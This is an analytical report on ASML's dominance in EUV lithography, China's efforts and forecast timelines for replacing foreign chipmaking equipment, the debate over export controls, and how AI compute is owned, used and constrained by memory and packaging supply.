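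Much of the knowledge also develops at the factories that use the machines. ASML stations engineers there to keep the machines running around the clock, and they see faults that never occur at ASML's own facilities. When a wafer comes out badly, the cause may be the lithography machine or a step before or after it, and finding the cause requires people who understand both the machine and the other steps. The TSMC director responsible for EUV described the two companies as "one team". A rival that hired away ASML's engineers would still lack what TSMC's engineers know.

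A 2021 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, is the nearest thing to a measurement of how much this matters. AI Futures Project reports that CSET asked seven semiconductor experts which inputs held China back most in chipmaking equipment, and they ranked "talent with technical know-how" first. The panel was small, and its answer covers all kinds of talent, including skills that a good university could teach. But the answer is consistent with what members of China's EUV project have since said about their dependence on former ASML employees.

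A rival with every drawing, all the software and every supplier's specification for an EUV machine would gain a great deal, even if it employed nobody who had ever worked on one. It would know that tin works better than xenon and could skip most of the other approaches that failed.

But the rival could not make some of the parts. A drawing can specify how smooth a mirror has to be and how thick each layer is, but a technician who follows it exactly can still produce a poor mirror. The rival would have to redevelop Zeiss's methods of polishing, coating and measuring mirrors, along with Trumpf's way of building lasers. Then it would have to get the assembled machine to work. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and Dylan counts over 450,000 in the light source alone, presumably by a finer definition of a part. Engineers who had never seen a working machine would have to find which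 component was causing a fault. They would also need a chipmaker willing to run real wafers through an unreliable machine for years.

ASML's own experience suggests that this last stage can take years. ASML had the blueprints, people, suppliers and customers when it developed High NA, but still needed almost ten years to deliver a machine that met its full specification. Intel now uses High NA to make some layers of a processor in volume, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). ASML had not expected volume production until 2027. A rival that copied the standard EUV machine today would therefore be a generation behind.

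### Why ASML cannot quickly build more

Even ASML can't make as many machines as its customers want. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines that year. It planned to raise both numbers by 30% in 2027, to about 85 and 170, and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110 and 220.

By October, ASML expected its planned supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028. Some customers had asked about placing orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML had started the year with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, equal to about 14 months of sales at the 2025 rate.

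The tightest limit seems to be the optics. In its annual report for 2025, ASML acknowledged that Carl Zeiss SMT's capacity limits how many lithography machines ASML can make (James, 2026, *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*). Zeiss is expanding its site in Oberkochen, in southern Germany, but the first new building opened four years after the groundbreaking. ASML started work on a second large campus in Eindhoven only on 8 September 2026 (Xinhua, 2026, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*). New buildings also need trained people, whom both ASML and its suppliers have trouble finding.

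Suppliers also have a financial reason to be cautious about building factories for 2030, because the AI boom may not last until then. Chipmakers have often cut their orders in downturns, and ASML warns that it could not easily reduce its costs if that happened again.

Chip production can still grow faster than the number of machines. ASML's current standard EUV model handles 37% more wafers an hour than the one before it, and the company sells upgrades for machines that customers already own. Service and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion of ASML's €11.7 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026.

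### The other machines in the factory

American and Japanese companies dominate most of the markets for the other machines a chip factory needs. The shares in the table come from Lin and use data from around 2021, so they are only a rough guide to today's markets.

| Equipment | What it does | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma deposition | Lays thin films on the wafer | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), 91% |
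| Conductor etching | Removes unwanted conducting material | Applied Materials and Lam Research, 84% |
| Dielectric etching | Removes unwanted insulating material | Tokyo Electron (Japan), 60%; Lam Research, 36% |
| Resist coating | Applies the light-sensitive layer | Tokyo Electron and Screen (Japan), 96% |
| Electron-beam writing | Draws patterns without a mask | JEOL and NuFlare (Japan), 91% |

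American companies, chiefly Applied Materials and Axcelis, also lead in ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. KLA leads in inspection, where it competes with ASML.

Tacit knowledge matters for these machines too, but most of the markets have at least two strong suppliers. A chipmaker that could no longer buy dielectric etchers from Lam Research could turn to Tokyo Electron, unless the Japanese government also blocked the sale. Chipmakers have less choice in resist coating, where Lin found that only the two Japanese companies made coaters suitable for EUV and DUV lithography. A chipmaker therefore needs Japanese equipment to use an ASML machine.

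Newcomers have also got further in etching than in lithography. AMEC, a Chinese company, makes etchers that TSMC has used on its 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre lines, though not for the finest features. One likely reason is that etching consists of many separate jobs, so a new company can sell machines for the easier ones and use the income and experience to attempt the harder ones. A company developing an EUV machine, by contrast, earns nothing from it until the light source, the mirrors and the alignment all work together.

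### Ways around EUV

The only workaround chipmakers have used in volume for advanced processors is to expose the same layer several times with immersion DUV, shifting the pattern slightly each time. This can produce chips at the 7-nanometre node, but each extra exposure needs another mask and more processing and adds a chance of misalignment, so costs rise and fewer chips work. Chipmakers also remain heavily dependent on ASML. Lin put its share of the immersion market at 91%, and AI Futures Project puts it at 98.7%.

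Nanoimprint lithography forms the circuit pattern with a stamp instead of light, pressing the design into a soft layer on the wafer. It would therefore need neither the tin source nor the Zeiss mirrors. Canon has worked on it for years, but the stamp's tiny features wear out from contact with the wafer. Dylan calls this an unsolved problem and reports that analysts do not expect nanoimprint to replace EUV for leading chips soon.

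Electron beams can already draw lines fine enough for chipmaking. In 2025 the city government of Hangzhou announced a Chinese electron-beam machine that it said could draw lines 8 nanometres wide. According to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the machine does not rival ASML's because its beam draws the pattern point by point, while an EUV machine projects a whole pattern at once.

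By a rough calculation, a single electron beam would need about eight days to pattern a standard wafer, a job that takes an EUV machine 16 seconds. This assumes the beam covers a billion spots a second, each 10 nanometres across, and that the 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 7 × 10¹⁴ of them. More beams would help, but ASML's new inspection machine, which has 25 electron beams, is only about ten times as fast as a single-beam one. The same gain in writing would still leave each wafer taking about 20 hours. Electron beams are useful for making masks and prototypes, where a factory needs only a few copies.

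Other projects try to make EUV light with particle accelerators. xLight, an American company, wants to use an accelerator and free-electron lasers, and to pipe the light to several ASML machines in the same factory. Researchers associated with Tsinghua University in Beijing are working on another accelerator method, steady-state microbunching, and have reportedly received money for a test site. An accelerator could provide far more power than exploding tin droplets, but it would replace only Cymer and Trumpf's part of the machine. Anyone building a rival machine would still need the mirrors, masks and alignment. xLight does not try to replace these, since its customers would be the owners of ASML machines.

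Substrate, another American company, is trying to compete with ASML by building a complete machine that uses X-rays. Researchers explored X-ray lithography in the 1990s as an alternative to EUV, but the industry chose EUV. AI Futures Project considers Substrate's plan more speculative than xLight's and advises heavy scepticism about all these light sources, though it does not rule them out. Any of them would still have to be developed from a working beam into a machine that a factory can run day and night, which took ASML from 2006 to 2019.

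## How long China needs to replace foreign equipment

Replacement time is how long a buyer that has lost its supplier needs to obtain the input another way at commercial scale. A new lithography machine has to pass several stages before it reaches commercial scale, and each can take years.

A prototype must first produce light of the right wavelength and send it through the optics. It must then print a working chip, which requires the mirrors or lenses, the mask and the alignment to all work together at least once. Next, a chipmaker's engineers must qualify the machine by installing it on a production line, running wafers through it for months and comparing the results with those from machines they already trust. They check how many wafers it prints an hour, how often it breaks down and what share of the chips work (the yield). Finally, the manufacturer must build the machine in quantity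 and supply customers with spare parts and repairs.

ASML's EUV technology took 18 years to go from a working prototype to commercial chip production. *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, 2025) dates the working prototype to 2001. ASML had a full prototype of a production machine in 2010 and a model for high-volume production in 2017, and the first commercial chips made with EUV followed in 2019.

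China lost access to EUV machines in 2019, when the Netherlands blocked a sale under US pressure, so it has already been waiting seven years. Chinese chipmakers can still buy some older immersion DUV models from ASML. If those sales are cut off, any work they have already done on a substitute will shorten the wait.

### The June 2026 forecast

AI Futures Project published its forecast in June 2026 with The Substrate (a publication, not the similarly named X-ray lithography company). The forecast has two milestones: large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, and of Chinese EUV machines that can make 5-nanometre chips. ASML is almost the only company that has reached either, so the forecasters based their time estimates mainly on its history.

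One method takes the time the whole industry needed and adds it to the year China started. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988, and TSMC began 7-nanometre production 30 years later, in 2018. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long China's leading lithography company, began work in 2002, so the same 30 years would end in 2032. The count can also start from each company's first sale of a KrF machine, an early type of DUV machine. ASML shipped its first in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7-nanometre production, and SMEE sold its first in 2011, which gives 2038.

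The other method matches China's best machine to the ASML machine it most resembles, then estimates that China will need as long as ASML did to advance from there. In 2025 Yuliangsheng, a Chinese company with links to Huawei, had a 28-nanometre immersion prototype that the forecasters judged similar to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight years from that point to produce a machine capable of making 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC was making them commercially 11 years after the 2007 machines.

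The industry took 23 years to bring EUV from the American research consortium of 1997 to TSMC's 5-nanometre production in 2020. China's effort began either in 2015, when the "Made in China 2025" industrial plan made EUV a goal, or around 2021, when Huawei took a central role. The forecasters matched China's 2025 EUV prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before commercial 5-nanometre production.

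| Milestone | Method | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm immersion DUV | Industry history | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| 7 nm immersion DUV | Matching ASML's machines | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry history | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV | Matching ASML's machines | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

AI Futures Project concluded that forecasts should start from the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, and that forecasting either in the 2020s requires a strong justification.

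The two methods agree fairly well, but both rely on the same company's history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The starting points are also debatable, because SMEE started more or less from nothing in 2002, whereas ASML grew out of an existing project at Philips. If the count for immersion DUV starts at ASML's founding in 1984, the gap to 2018 is 34 years and SMEE's date moves from 2032 to 2036.

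Another problem is that the dates may be too late. In 2007 no chipmaker was ready to make 7-nanometre chips, so the 11 years that followed partly reflect how long the industry took to move from one node to the next. China does not have to wait for that, because SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips by repeated exposure on ASML's immersion machines. SMIC could add a good enough Chinese machine to a production process it already knows how to run.

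### Reasons for earlier or later dates

AI Futures Project treats these dates as a baseline to adjust. China can read decades of published EUV research, steal ASML's files, hire its former employees and take apart the DUV machines it has already bought, including about 180 imported between 2021 and 2024. Its suppliers can invest without being sure of a profit because the state is paying. The third round of China's national chip fund has $48 billion, and lithography is one of its targets. China could also want more than 100 EUV machines a year, whereas ASML's first EUV customers wanted tens. AI may help as well, first with the millions of lines of code that run an EUV machine and later with simulations that replace some physical experiments, though the forecasters are very unsure how much time this would save.

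Most of the likely delays come after a prototype exists. Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to use domestic lithography machines, and SMEE has sold hardly any of its 90-nanometre model. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had dared to switch on such a machine in its factory. Chinese chipmakers also have less experience than TSMC or Intel in tracing the cause of a bad wafer. Export controls on etching, deposition and measuring equipment make it harder to test a lithography machine at advanced nodes. Even for older DUV machines, Chinese companies make less than 1% of the light-sensitive chemicals used, so a fully Chinese scanner might still depend on Japanese supplies.

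The advantages therefore help most with designing and building a prototype. State money can also support the later factory trials, but chipmakers would still have to give up production time to test an inferior machine. This is a good reason to reduce the time estimates for the early stages more than those for the later ones.

Other forecasters expect faster progress on immersion DUV. The Swiss bank UBS expects China to produce these machines in high volume within two to five years but considers EUV machines unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030.

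Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A Chinese company that sold dozens of immersion machines for 28-nanometre chips in 2029 would fulfil UBS's forecast but would not have reached the 7-nanometre milestone. ASML's EUV machines were arguably "pre-commercial" for 13 years. The forecasts for EUV are close. UBS places China roughly where ASML was in 2004, about 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. If China took as long, it would mass-produce them in about 2041.

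### The immersion machines of July 2026

A month after the forecast, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set up the company in 2023, and it has since taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Its customers are the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

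ASML's shares fell 8% on the day of the first report. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as undercutting the June forecast, which was barely a month old.

However, the machines are still being tested for production use. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that factory testing had begun. They reportedly print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with repeated exposures. But the company has published no figures for speed or alignment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that building a handful of machines is much easier than building ones that perform well over thousands of wafers.

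Five machines are about 4% of the 130 that ASML can make this year. If both companies meet their plans for 2027, Aishengna's output of 20 will equal about 12% of ASML's 170. A more useful comparison for China is its past imports of about 45 DUV machines of all types a year. Twenty good immersion machines would replace a substantial part of that supply, though Aishengna's are unlikely to be as productive as ASML's.

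The news brings the forecast forward by about a year. AI Futures Project already knew that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's prototype and that mass production might start in 2027. It expected the 2027 machine to resemble the NXT:1950i, which ASML shipped in 2009. From that year, ASML took six years to reach its 7-nanometre-capable model, and TSMC took nine to reach commercial 7-nanometre production. If Aishengna matched the NXT:1950i in 2026, the same intervals would give 2032 and 2035, instead of the forecast's 2033 and 2036. Nobody outside the programme can yet confirm that Aishengna's machines are that good.

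The July news shows that Chinese companies can build an immersion machine. It is also a reason not to judge how far the whole country has progressed by SMEE's history. Yuliangsheng was founded 20 years after SMEE, but by September 2025 it had an immersion machine on trial at SMIC, while SMEE had never sold one.

China still depends on foreign suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical parts for the new machines come from Japan and that supply delays limited output to about five machines in 2026. To build 20 in 2027, Aishengna needs either more Japanese parts or Chinese replacements for them. In November, SMEE claimed that more than 90% of the key components in its machines for wafer factories were Chinese and that the machines were entering volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But the company's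 most advanced machine on the market is a 90-nanometre model that does not use immersion, so SMEE's suppliers may not be able to make the parts Aishengna needs.

The best evidence of progress would be production wafers from SMIC, Hua Hong or CXMT, with figures for speed and yield. Deliveries of close to 20 machines in 2027 would show that Aishengna had solved its parts problem. Repeat orders, especially from customers that could still have bought from ASML, would be more informative than first orders, which the government can arrange. Volume production of 7-nanometre chips on Chinese machines before about 2030 would show that the June forecast was badly wrong.

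### The Shenzhen prototype and the engineers who built it

China's EUV programme is at an earlier stage. A team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in a secure Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor. Reuters, citing mainly two anonymous people with knowledge of the project, reported in December 2025 that it produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted the machine to make chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

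In 2019, China began a campaign to recruit chip experts working abroad. Signing bonuses started at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and recruits got help buying a home. The Shenzhen team especially sought recently retired, Chinese-born engineers, who knew ASML's technology and faced fewer professional constraints than current employees. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and found former ASML colleagues there who were also using aliases. Another recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light-source technology. His team at a Shanghai research institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

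ASML has few ways to stop this. Its employees sign confidentiality agreements, but these are difficult to enforce in China, and European privacy law limits how closely the company can track former employees. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He declared bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continues to work in Beijing with state support.

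The people Reuters interviewed said that reverse-engineering ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without these recruits. A determined government can therefore acquire some of the tacit knowledge behind the machines by hiring people who have it. Recruitment helped less with the mirrors. The prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the team could not obtain optics like Zeiss's, and the Chinese institute that supplied the alternative still has to refine its optics considerably.

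The team also used parts from old ASML machines, parts from ASML's suppliers bought on second-hand markets, and parts from Nikon and Canon. Intermediary companies sometimes hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and rebuild them while a camera films each desk. Salvaged parts are good enough for building one prototype and learning how the machine works, but they cannot supply a production line that makes dozens of machines a year.

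Reuters suggested that the prototype could put China years ahead of analysts' expectations, but its 2028 and 2030 dates are for working chips, while the June forecast is for commercial production at scale. ASML took two to four years to get from its demonstration machines to a full prototype. At that pace, China would have one between 2027 and 2029. Commercial 5-nanometre production began ten years after ASML's full prototype. A first Chinese EUV chip in 2028 would therefore be roughly on the forecast's schedule.

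Techzine's *How close is China’s EUV project to eliminating ASML’s monopoly?* predicts that China will develop EUV machines much faster than ASML did, because it has former ASML staff and knows that EUV works commercially. That is plausible for the next few years, but Chinese mirror makers would probably still need to learn volume production.

### The light source of October 2026

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Chinese company founded two years earlier, showed a prototype EUV light source at a trade fair in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reported the company's figures of more than 15 watts of output and 90% Chinese-made components. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) adds that the company lists more than 100 hours of continuous operation and that its staff at the fair put mass production three to five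 years away.

Langdao's use of domestic parts is the more important achievement, given how much the Shenzhen team relied on salvaged parts. The device's power is still very low. ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026), and its production sources now deliver about 600 watts. With a fortieth of the light, a machine that normally prints 220 wafers an hour would print five or six if printing time rose in proportion. A research group in Harbin has reportedly reached about 100 watts by a different method, which would make its source more powerful than Langdao's.

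A light source is only one part of an EUV machine. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, the optics, the masks and the vacuum environment each took around ten years to get close to ready for volume production. China can develop them in parallel, but a delay in any one would hold up the whole machine.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China makes such announcements to persuade the United States and its allies that the restrictions are pointless, according to Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. He said China had announced an older type of lithography machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Another Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, said state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. Ahn accepts that a one-off demonstration of a complete Chinese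 EUV system is possible, but thinks a machine for high-volume manufacturing is unlikely within ten years.

The next test of China's EUV effort is whether the Shenzhen machine can print a wafer. After that, the most useful sign of progress would be a chipmaker installing several machines with Chinese mirrors and running them daily. An announcement of a more powerful light source would be much weaker evidence.

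### Do export controls speed up replacement?

ASML has argued for years that export controls encourage China to build its own machines. In September 2023 Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, said the controls were forcing Chinese companies "to become very innovative". In October 2026 its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the MATCH Act, a US bill to further restrict sales of DUV machines, would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026). He hoped American politicians would come to see the bill as a bad idea after the midterm elections (Nieuws.nl, *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod*, 2026).

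ASML has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year. The argument still deserves an answer. It can be set out as follows:

1. As long as Chinese chipmakers can buy foreign machines, they have little reason to use worse domestic ones.
2. Export controls cut off the foreign machines or make their supply uncertain, so chipmakers turn to domestic suppliers.
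3. Domestic suppliers improve faster when they have paying customers and real wafers to learn from.
4. This benefit is greater than the harm the controls do to the same suppliers by denying them foreign parts, equipment and expertise.

If all four are true, China becomes independent sooner with export controls than without them.

SMEE's history supports the opening premise well. The company had state backing for two decades, but chipmakers that could get ASML's machines did not want SMEE's. ASML's experience with TSMC supports the idea that suppliers learn from their customers' factories.

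There is also good evidence that buyers have switched to domestic equipment. It made up 35% of Chinese chipmakers' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier and above the government's 30% target, according to industry association figures that Tom's Hardware cites. The domestic share passed 40% in etching and thin-film deposition and reached 25% in measuring equipment. YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, bought roughly half its equipment from American companies before US restrictions applied to it in 2022, and is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce.

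Lithography has the lowest domestic share, at 18%, and most of that is machines for older chips and packaging. This figure does not clearly count for or against ASML's argument. The share is low even though the United States and its allies have restricted lithography more tightly than almost anything else, which could count against the argument. But chipmakers could still buy many of ASML's DUV machines, and they did, as the argument would predict. Lithography machines are also harder to copy than other equipment.

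The larger difficulty is that the government was also pushing chipmakers to buy Chinese equipment. Since the end of 2025, chipmakers that add capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. ASML could reasonably attribute this rule to the export controls, because a government that fears another cutoff wants its factories to be ready. But China might have adopted the rule anyway as industrial policy. The rule also makes future market shares less informative, since a chipmaker may now buy a Chinese machine it would otherwise reject.

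China wanted independence from foreign equipment long before the controls. SMEE was founded in 2002 as part of a state technology programme, the government started another lithography project in 2008, and the 2015 industrial plan included EUV. But the 2002 programme failed to produce the machine it was meant to, and few customers bought SMEE's later machines. This suggests that wanting independence was not enough while better foreign machines were available. The more successful EUV effort began in 2019, the year China lost access to ASML's EUV machines and the United States restricted sales to Huawei. The timing fits ASML's argument but does not prove it.

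The weakest premise is that the benefit exceeds the harm. People involved in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. They are better placed than most to know, and they gave a specific reason, the lack of Zeiss optics. But they were comparing their progress with what it would have been if they could have bought the parts they wanted. They could not easily tell whether the project would have had the same money and urgency if SMIC had been free to order EUV machines.

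ASML's argument also leaves out what China loses while it waits for its own EUV machines. Suppose the controls bring forward the first large-scale use of Chinese EUV machines from 2045 to 2038. China would be independent seven years sooner, but its chipmakers would have gone without EUV for 19 years, from 2019 to 2038. A government could accept ASML's argument and still keep the controls if it mainly wants to limit China's supply of advanced chips over the next decade. It would have more reason to worry about speeding up China's independence if it wants China to remain dependent in the 2040s.

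Better data could show how much of the switch to domestic suppliers comes from the controls. Researchers could compare the purchases of chipmakers that lost access to American tools in 2022 with those of similar Chinese chipmakers that did not, using figures from before the half-domestic rule. If both groups moved to Chinese suppliers at the same rate, Chinese government policy would be the likelier cause. Researchers could also compare restricted and unrestricted types of equipment. The argument depends on the machines getting better, which rising sales alone would not show. Yield and speed in the factory would be more useful evidence, as would sales to foreign chipmakers, because the Chinese government cannot order them to buy.

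The Japanese parts in Aishengna's machines could provide evidence on the harm. If Japan stopped exporting them and production stayed low for years, the controls would have delayed replacement. If Chinese suppliers replaced them with equally good parts within a year or two, ASML's argument would look much stronger.

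## High-performance computing: who makes, owns and uses it

China's lack of advanced lithography machines limits how many AI accelerators it can make. It limits Chinese developers less, because they can also buy foreign accelerators, smuggle them in or rent time on them abroad. Different parties often make, own, host and use the same chips.

Nvidia designed the chips in Colossus 2, a data centre in the US state of Tennessee, and TSMC manufactured them. SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the users are Anthropic, Cursor, Reflection and SpaceXAI itself.

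### Who owns the chips and where they are

Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides the 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Nvidia's B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

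Any share of this total goes out of date quickly. The computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Google's TPU shipments doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all chipmakers together had sold by the end of 2025.

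Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, about a quarter of the total, largely because of its own TPUs. Meta had a little over a tenth.

To get these shares, Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, then assigns the chips to buyers using company disclosures and reports of large purchases. It counts a chip when the supplier records the revenue, which can be months before the chip is running. It counts rented chips as the cloud company's and groups many smaller owners into a single "other" category. It leaves out smuggled chips and Chinese chips that Huawei did not design. The latter add only about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the world total, according to figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*.

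Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that Chinese companies had made or legally imported about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or 6% of the total. Adding its central estimate for smuggled chips would raise China's share to about 9%.

Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production figures to work out where AI compute is located. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American figure is close to the hyperscalers' 71% only by coincidence. The hyperscalers have data centres in many countries, and other companies, such as SpaceX, own large ones in the United States.

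H100-equivalents measure capacity for training better than capacity for inference, which depends more on how fast memory can supply data. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips before the United States restricted them. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they are slow at arithmetic, but ChinaTalk argues that an H20 may serve users better than an H100. These shares therefore probably understate China's capacity to run models.

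### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own enormous numbers of chips, but have to share them with other parts of the business. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of what five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
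| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The figure for OpenAI is among the more certain ones because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips, using assumptions about which generations of chip OpenAI had rented. The figure for DeepMind is much less certain. Google says that about half its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but it doesn't say how it divides the rest between DeepMind and other uses, such as recommending videos.

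The central estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million chips. Their share of the world's working chips depends on how many of the 20 million sold were running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers had 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and their share was 51%. Epoch AI concluded that the share was probably under half, which seems right but depends on the shorter delay.

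The count also excludes chips that cloud companies use to sell access to the developers' models. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and including those chips might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%.

Much of the world's AI compute is therefore used for other things, such as choosing advertisements, generating video or running smaller developers' models. The leading developers can still grow by outbidding the companies that use it this way. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year while the world's stock has tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's stock, and theirs kept quadrupling each year while the total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on they could grow only about as fast as chip production.

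### Why production cannot grow at will

An accelerator's design fixes how much logic, HBM and packaging it needs, so the scarcest component sets the output.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how the scarcest component of AI chips has changed. Packaging was scarcest in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and the four companies' share fell to 80–85%.

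High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the tighter limit during 2025. US export controls cut off most Chinese buyers, but American chip designers soon absorbed the supply, partly because newer chips need more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200. By the second half of 2025, the four designers were buying nearly all the world's HBM. HBM made up about two-thirds of their component costs, up from half at the start of 2024.

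Logic wafers were easier to get than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers, and they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones, computers and networking equipment, who used most of the rest. There is little HBM to win from other buyers because nearly all of it already goes to AI. The supply of logic wafers that AI designers could win from other buyers will also shrink as Nvidia moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

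By May 2026 all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reported that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Renting a GPU cost about 30% more than at the start of the year. Packaging capacity was less scarce, but TSMC has to keep expanding it because packages are getting larger. The largest packages in 2026 have room for about 5.5 full-size dies, and TSMC plans room for 14 by 2028, so the same capacity would then produce far fewer chips.

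To see how a memory shortage spreads, suppose Nvidia plans to build 400,000 B300s, with the combined computing power of about 1 million H100s. That is a little less than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Each B300 has two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so Nvidia needs 800,000 working dies, 3.2 million stacks and enough packaging capacity for 400,000 chips.

If the memory makers could deliver only 2.4 million stacks, a quarter less than Nvidia needs, Nvidia could finish 300,000 chips, which would provide 750,000 H100-equivalents. The remaining 200,000 logic dies would go unused until more memory arrived.

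Nvidia could redesign the chip to use six memory stacks, so that the same amount of memory would be enough for all 400,000 chips. On paper, output would return to 1 million H100-equivalents, but each chip would have only 216 gigabytes of memory and receive data more slowly, so it would be worse at running large models. Nvidia may do something similar with its planned Rubin Ultra. That chip was first reported to have a terabyte of memory, but Epoch AI notes more recent reports of versions with as little as 192 gigabytes.

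To end the shortage, the memory makers need new factories and more machines. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's production lines and even its EUV machines. But ASML can't meet demand for those machines in 2027 or 2028, so a customer's money might move SK hynix ahead of another chipmaker in the queue without adding much to the total supply of chips. Nvidia would also need the packaging capacity to use any extra memory.

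### Why connected chips are worth more for training

During training, groups of chips process different examples and then combine their corrections to the model's weights before starting the next step, so a slow connection delays all of them.

In Nvidia's current systems, each of the 72 accelerators in a rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others. Outside the rack, the rate drops to 100 gigabytes a second. A model the size of DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, so a full set of corrections to them, at two bytes each, is about 1.3 terabytes. Sending it would take 1.5 seconds inside the rack, 13 seconds at the slower rate outside it, and 18 minutes over a 10-gigabit internet connection. A training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

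Engineers shorten these delays by sending different parts of the data over many links at once and by letting chips calculate during the transfer. Even so, 100,000 chips in one data centre with a fast network can train a model that the same chips could not practically train if they were spread across a thousand separate server rooms. Scattering chips does less harm to inference, because a single request needs relatively few of them.

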